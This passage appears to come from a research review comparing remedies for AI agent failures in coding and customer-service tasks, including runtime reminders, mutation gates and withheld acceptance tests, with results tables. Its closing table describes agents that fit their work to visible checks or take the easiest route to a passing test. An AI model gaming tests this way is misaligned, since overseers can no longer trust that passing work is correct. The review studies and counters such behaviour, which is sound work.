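Wu and colleagues also tried several versions on 278 simulated customer-service conversations, with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent:

| What the working agent received | Conversations handled successfully |
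|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0% |
| All the notes, at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders written without any notes | 60.8% |
| Reminders based on the notes, only when judged useful | 61.2% |
| Reminders based on the notes, at every step | 61.5% |

The results of the three versions with reminders differ by only two conversations. Wu and colleagues prefer selective reminders because they did best when the three types of customer service had equal weight. But reminders written without notes did nearly as well overall, so a large part of the benefit may have come from having a stronger model look over the agent's recent work. This requires an extra call to an expensive model at every step. Reminders sometimes raised needless concerns that led to extra checking. In another experiment, a smaller, untrained helper slightly lowered the working agent's score.

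In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested reminders in coding tasks with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. On 200 tasks, reminders reduced all four kinds of error the researchers counted, including ignoring tool feedback and changing code without evidence that it needed changing. Each reminder applied only to the agent's next decision, so that old advice wouldn't interfere later.

Runtime reminders take up context and have to suit a particular harness, so Luo and colleagues also trained the model to behave as if it had received them. After this training, errors without reminders fell from 446 to 222. But the training also included 8,000 successful coding attempts and 2,000 examples of following instructions, which may account for part of the improvement.

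### Which explanation does each remedy assume?

Each remedy depends on an assumption about why agents fail, and so should fail in different circumstances:

| Remedy | What it assumes about the agent | When it should do little good |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial skill | It doesn't know how to use the technique | It knows how, but doesn't apply that knowledge |
| Short skill aimed at known mistakes | It knows enough, but follows poor habits | It can't build the kind of test the skill asks for |
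| SATISFIX | It has accepted a choice that departs from the request | It never noticed the requirement |
| Reminders during the task | It has lost the requirement, or has a recall-compliance gap | It or its supervisor has misread the requirement |
| Mutation gate | It stops once its own tests pass, however weak they are | The code and tests share a mistake |
| Withheld acceptance tests | Its own tests repeat its misreading, or it fits its work to visible checks | The withheld tests also omit the deciding constraint |
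| Tests in a separate package | It takes the easiest route to a passing test | Trivial tests also pass through the public interface |

The poor results of the three published skills are some evidence that agents need more than a tutorial. But those skills were general guides to testing, and none explained how to build valid Zstandard frames, so agents may still have lacked knowledge of this format.
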